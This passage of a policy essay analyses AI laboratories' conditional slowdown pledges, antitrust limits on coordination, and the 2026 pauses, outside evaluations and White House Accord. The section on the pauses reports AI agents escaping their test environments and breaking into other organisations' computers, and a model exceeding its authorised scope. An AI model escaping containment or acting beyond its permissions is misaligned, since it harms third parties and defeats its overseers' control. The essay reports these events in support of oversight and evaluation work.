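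Matching pledges become harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows. Anthropic will match its rivals' precautions only if every relevant competitor can show that its own models are safe. If each of four competitors has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 41 per cent chance that all four will. If one fails, Anthropic need not match even the three that succeeded.

### When each promise waits for the other

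If two racing laboratories each promise to slow down once the other verifiably has, both go on racing. Both keep their promises, and each gets 2 in every period instead of 4. If they had started out slow, the same promises would have kept them slow.

If every company adopted Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals, none would have to make a strong case for safety until all the others had. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by saying it intends to invest in demonstrations of its own safety that others can check, which amounts to going first on evidence, though not on delay. Tech Trenches saw the same weakness in Anthropic's June pledge, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is right for any pledge that depends on every rival acting, if one of them has already decided not to.

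A laboratory can slow down first for a limited time. With the stag-hunt payoffs, a laboratory that slows down alone for one period gets 0 instead of 2. If its rival then follows and both hold back for five periods, it gains 2 per period, or 10 in all. Going first is therefore worthwhile if the rival is more than 20 per cent likely to follow, compared with the two-thirds that a single simultaneous choice requires. Geoffrey Irving's proposal to stop and resume if nobody follows has this structure. The calculation leaves out any lasting loss of ground, which would raise the 20 per cent threshold. A rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs will follow only if it expects the first laboratory to resume racing otherwise.

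Companies could also make their pledges depend on rivals' promises instead of their conduct. Each would announce that it will slow down on a certain date if its rivals have published the same announcement by then. All the conditions can be met at once, so no company has to wait for another to slow down first. When the date arrives, each must still decide whether to slow down without knowing whether the others will. This is an ordinary stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma, but one in which every company has already promised to slow down.

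A third way out is to slow down in small steps. If a company divides its slowdown into ten equal parts and takes each only after its rival has taken the previous one, it loses about 0.2 instead of 2 if the rival betrays it. This suits measures that come in degrees, like the length of a delay, better than a decision about whether to start training a model.

### What a working condition needs

Rivals cannot rely on a conditional pledge unless they can tell when its condition has been met. The condition should therefore be something outsiders can observe, such as the release of a model or the publication of a test result. The start of a training run is a poor choice. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the run it postponed in November, so a rival that had promised to match the delay would have had only Anthropic's word that the run was delayed.

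Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and a company with a stake in the answer is a bad judge. A company that wants to race will tend to conclude that its rivals have loosened their safeguards rather than restrained themselves. Even an honest company will be unsure, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether its scenarios apply. An outside judge could make mistakes and still be adequate, as long as those mistakes did not all favour the company that made the pledge.

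The promised response has to be definite enough for a rival to plan around, so "we will delay" is better than "we may adjust". The promise also has to last. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change to the policy, the board can approve it after consulting the Trust, and the company need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect. A rival that had slowed down because of the old text could learn of the change only that day.

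Finally, the companies need a way to restore the arrangement after a false alarm. Suppose each of two companies reviews the other's conduct every quarter, and each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding that the other has loosened its safeguards. If one such finding ends the arrangement for good, the chance that a mistake ends it is 34 per cent within a year and 56 per cent within two.

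Copying the rival's last move does not solve this. If A wrongly believes that B has raced, A races in the next period. B responds by racing in the following period, while A slows down again because it saw B hold back. The two then take turns racing. In the stag hunt this earns each an average of 1.5, less than the 2 they would get by racing together. A better rule limits the response to a fixed period, after which both companies return to restraint unless the judge has confirmed a breach.

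The table scores the written clauses on these four points.

| Clause | Observable trigger | Judge | Stated response | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | No, it turns on rivals' unreleased models | Its own executives | Yes, delay | Yes, the delay ends if the lead does |
| Anthropic, when all rivals are careful | Partly, if rivals publish their safety cases | Its own executives | Yes, match them, with delay if needed | Only by implication |
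| Anthropic, when one rival does better | Partly | Its own executives | Weak, "significant effort" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Partly, releases are public but safeguards less so | OpenAI | Partly, it "may adjust" down to a floor | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No | Not named | No | Not stated |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | No, it needs a forecast | Not named | Yes, stop competing and assist | Not stated |

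None of these pledges has an outside judge. Anthropic's commitments are strongest on the response, and their external review requirement could develop into outside judgement. The company must get a review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. But the reviewers comment on Anthropic's reasoning about risk and do not decide whether a competitor has met the condition.

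OpenAI has since proposed a condition that comes closer to working. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested common standards under which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. If every developer faced the same thresholds, none would have to wait for the others. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the standards are meant to keep careful developers from falling behind.

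The trigger would be perplexity, together with other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its own internal code, and third parties cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. Altman and Brockman also left open who would enforce the limits, so the proposal improves on the 2025 clause mainly in the response it prescribes.

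### Whether Anthropic was right to drop its promise

Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone can make the world less safe. If one developer pauses to work on safety while the others carry on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research or work for the public's benefit. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

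The argument is that S is worse than P, which is true in both games, so it is a sound objection to unconditional promises in either. How much safety a lone pause provides depends on how the danger accumulates. If any single careless developer can cause the whole catastrophe, as in the RAND model, a company that pauses alone falls behind and protects nobody. If each racer adds to the danger, as each company's models might add to the number of cyberattacks, a lone pause removes that company's share. Anthropic recognises both cases, since it promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms even if they add little to the risk others have created.

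Critics reply that the old promise plainly read as unconditional, and that a company that had always meant to wait for its rivals should have said so. The timing also supports their case. Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before any rival's conduct had tested it. Rivals now have reason to wonder how long the replacement will last.

The claim that a careful company has to stay at the front is also weaker than it looks. Amodei concedes in a footnote to his November essay that the "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a company's responsible practices, still works to some extent when that company is not leading. Mowshowitz cites this to argue that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and that its effort to lead draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. If he is right, S is not as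 bad as Anthropic supposes.

But a promise that would hurt a company too much to keep would have given its rivals little assurance either. If the penalty for breaking its word were larger than the gain from exploiting a cooperator but smaller than the loss from being exploited, Anthropic would break an unconditional promise to slow down when others raced, but keep a promise to slow down if they did. That is a good reason to make the promise conditional. The case for the conditions Anthropic chose is much weaker, because they do not cover a close race and no outsider can check when they apply.

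### What the law makes of "we will if you will"

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing to reduce their industry's output, but it lets each company slow down on its own. A matching pledge is hard to classify because one company makes it alone, but it also invites others to do the same. In September four consumers sued the companies, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A court need not accept the plaintiffs' reading, but "we will if you will" followed by "we agree" resembles an offer and an acceptance more than two separate decisions.

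*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei requested an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

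Officials were unreceptive. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that incumbents were trying to keep out competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought the current rules could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these remarks, points out that they fit some kinds of cooperation better than others. Sharing information about attacks and vulnerabilities resembles the exchange of cybersecurity data that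 the agencies approved in 2014. Discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development comes much closer to an agreement on output.

Lawyers disagree about whether safety could justify such an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat one as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research would only partly cover it. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law permits restrictions that are a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose their words badly. He says they could have announced joint work on safety protocols and let slower releases follow from it.

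Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, which reports Lawrence's and Bergmayer's views, also reports a warning from Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, that companies that agree not to adopt safety measures could face a charge of fixing quality. European regulators fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Two companies that arranged to relax their safeguards together would be in that position, but a company that relaxes its own independently after a rival does is not.

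The features that make a pledge work are also evidence of an illegal agreement, as Felstead observed of pauses. A trigger that rivals can observe may require them to share information about capabilities, a common judge looks like joint management, and a stated response with a way to resume cooperation requires continuing contact between them. Vague endorsements are legally safer but provide little assurance, and a company that acts alone risks S, the payoff for cooperating when rivals do not.

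Government could fill some of the gap without granting an exemption. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement in advance, and it has considered new guidance on safety cooperation. According to Mondaq, however, guidance binds only the agencies' own enforcement decisions, so private plaintiffs like the four consumers could still sue. A public body could also judge whether the trigger had occurred, so that the companies would not have to judge one another. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* moves in this direction, asking for collective action by the laboratories together with government measures to help monitor and coordinate them.

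Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it a pretext for a cartel. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Like asking for a law, asking for both does not show which game a company is playing, since a cartel would do the same. An exemption limited to discussing safety standards and checking compliance would give companies in a stag hunt most of what they need, without allowing the enforceable limits on output that a cartel depends on.

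## What the companies did in 2026

Some of the companies slowed down in 2026, and their conduct can be compared with how a company would act in each game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a company would never hold back if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and it would use a rival's pause to pull ahead. In a stag hunt, it would hold back when it expected its rivals to do the same, and speed up again once it learned that they had not. In a harmony game, it would hold back whatever its rivals did.

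A company may also stop work that is damaging the company itself. Its choice then doesn't depend on its rivals, as in the version of the RAND model where each country bears only its own risk. Such a pause looks like harmony, but it is little evidence that the company would hold back to prevent a shared catastrophe.

### The pauses and delays

Between July and September, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic several times escaped the environments meant to contain them, and some broke into other organisations' computers. The table lists the main acts of restraint that the companies disclosed or the press reported from August onwards. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

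| When | Company | What it held back | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, over by 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Securing and monitoring its research systems |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence that the model was aligned |
| Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Alignment and security |
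| Disclosed by 15 September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Safety and security |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Repairing its containment |
| Planned for October, shelved by 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November to January | Anthropic | First stage of training its next flagship model | Pacing |

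Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security standards among OpenAI's August measures delayed its frontier research, and that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI also kept many training and evaluation jobs for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. According to Business Standard, it also delayed parts of Astra's release.

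The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work but was shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training.

The two OpenAI pauses lasted 25 days in total, more than a quarter of a three-month lead. OpenAI lost less than 25 days of progress, because it continued smaller training runs in August. Even so, a company in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would not have accepted the loss unless it expected to gain from the pause itself.

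### What rivals did in the same weeks

Companies kept releasing models around the time of the pauses. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, on 10 August, according to the Hindustan Times, and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI's first pause was probably under way at the time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its own pause. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's second pause ended, but restricted access at first.

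The releases are evidence that rivals carried on much as before, but they don't show whether any of them sped up to take advantage of a pause, as rivals would in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that launches a model in September has usually been building it for months, so the launch isn't evidence that it is developing the next one faster. Outsiders could not see how fast Anthropic, Google or xAI were training.

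Rivals also had little chance to respond. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* shows that OpenAI had already finished its two-week August pause when it announced the pause, though its largest run was still on hold with no restart date. The September pause became public around the 25th, six days before it ended. OpenAI did not say until 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

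For those 22 days, a rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought OpenAI was still holding back. If the rival had slowed down in response, it would have unknowingly done so alone. This was a real case of the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that wants others to match its restraint would do better to announce a pause when it starts and announce the end on the day it happens.

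None of the companies publicly cited a rival's conduct as its reason for pausing. In August, Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that the company would meet higher safety standards even when doing so slowed its development, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of its Muse model in September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported. He seems to have thought that Meta should delay that model whatever anyone else did, which makes that one choice a harmony game.

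OpenAI also resumed training because it had repaired its systems, and it did not complain that other companies had not paused too. If it had been in a stag hunt and had paused hoping others would follow, it would have had reason to complain.

The companies' silence about rivals is weak evidence, though, because their lawyers had reason to insist on it. A statement like "We paused because they paused" would have helped the consumers who sued the developers in September far more than anything Altman or Amodei had said.

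The timing of the pauses is also a poor guide to which game the companies are playing. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in August, and companies in a stag hunt would tend to slow down together. But each had just discovered that its agents had broken into other people's systems, which would have led both to pause at about the same time in any of the games.

### Other reasons to hold back

OpenAI might have had to pause in August and September even without rivals. It could not safely go on running agents that escaped from its test environments, so it paused partly to fix the problem. If a company in this position would pause 90 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma and 95 per cent of the time in a stag hunt, an observer who had thought the two games equally likely would put the chance of a stag hunt at 51 per cent after seeing the pause.

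The need for repairs explains some of the companies' restraint better than the rest. OpenAI did more than fix a network when it held its largest run until it had more evidence that the model would behave well. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported from a Wall Street Journal story, also has a commercial explanation, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

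Legal exposure gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have a claim against it. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said that the July break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company that expects to pay for the next incident has its own reason to be careful, even if its rivals are careless.

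Plans to list shares gave the companies reasons both to keep up their pace and to be careful. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and thinks the market's reaction gave them a strong incentive not to slow down. But another break-in just before a listing would have been expensive. In September Altman postponed OpenAI's listing on safety grounds, which relieved some of the pressure from investors at the cost of delaying a chance to raise money.

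Publicity is a more cynical explanation, but a poor one for the whole pause. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, described OpenAI's August announcement as the latest fashion in American AI for showing off powerful models. OpenAI may have welcomed the publicity, but it could have called Astra dangerous without stopping any training or using a fifth more computing power for monitoring.

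Anthropic's six-week delay in November is the hardest of these acts to explain as a repair, because no reported incident forced it. Anthropic gave something up if the original date was real, which outsiders cannot check. It did not make the delay depend on its rivals, which fits a harmony game for a delay of that length. OpenAI's perplexity figures and proposed thresholds date from the same month, but neither is a delay.

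### Outside evaluators

The clearest example of one company following another is the promise to admit outside evaluators. Amodei made the promise for Anthropic on 12 September, and Altman matched it for OpenAI the same day. OpenAI had already let outsiders examine the July break-in, but on a small scale. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site.

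How useful the promise is depends on how much the evaluators can see. On 29 September, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before its release could not have caught the July break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

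Anthropic gave that access to six people from the nonprofit METR and announced it on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator. The biosecurity group SecureBio, at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level.

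OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published principles for safety assessments, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Their terms differ, and the published ones are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

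| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Under way by 15 October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Whom evaluators may talk to | Employees generally | Staff OpenAI has approved, and others once OpenAI knows | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What the company may remove from reports | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of model design | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
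| Other limits on publishing | None by prior approval | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

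Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, where employees discuss problems (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

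By the end of November, Anthropic had let evaluators in. OpenAI had signed agreements, but Transluce's team was not due to start until December, and OpenAI still said it intended to do its two METR assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for doing this voluntarily but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

OpenAI only partly matched Anthropic on access. If access were a yes-or-no choice, OpenAI would have matched Anthropic in a stag hunt and done nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but a company can choose how much access to give. Letting in a few outsiders requires little of a company and wins it credit with recruits, officials and the public, while opening its unreleased models and internal messages to them risks its secrets. In any of the games, a company would give more access until the drawbacks outweighed the credit. OpenAI's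 partial match is therefore better evidence that pressure from a rival's example works on measures that require little sacrifice than that OpenAI would match a slowdown that requires a lot.

The agreements give rivals little information about one another's hidden progress. Transluce cannot publish anything about OpenAI's internal-only models, the ones OpenAI would use if it wanted to race in secret. METR is better placed because it is due to work inside both companies and could in principle compare them. But its announced work at both concerns risks and safeguards, and neither agreement gives it the job of assessing how fast the companies are moving.

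The California lawsuit probably did not lead to OpenAI's agreements. Transluce dated its announcement Friday 13 November, and ITPro reported the suit the following week. OpenAI may have expected a lawsuit, though, and it was also addressing policymakers in Washington.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its commitments as controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, and outside audits. The companies also promised board oversight. Donald Trump called the arrangement "self-policing".

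The Accord includes no promise to slow down. Hiring an auditor costs a large company very little compared with delaying a model, so companies have little temptation to break that promise, and even mild embarrassment could be enough to deter them. All six made the same promises on the same day, so none had to go first. Companies could keep promises like these even if they were in a prisoner's dilemma over speed.

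Little had come due by the end of November because the original promises had no published deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies and the White House set deadlines on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

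Anthropic and OpenAI had already started on outside assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both Amodei's September pledge and the Accord, while OpenAI's announcement presents its assessments as support for the Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement left out Altman's promise, and he thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord. A company with a strong promise and a weak one can cite the weak one to claim it has kept its word. The press coverage of the two programmes mentions no equivalent at Google, Meta or xAI.

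The government could still add a penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. A federal task force announced on 4 October also has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If those days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February, one day after the companies' last deadline. A company that wants to avoid binding rules therefore has a reason to meet its deadlines, even if it expects the other five to miss theirs.
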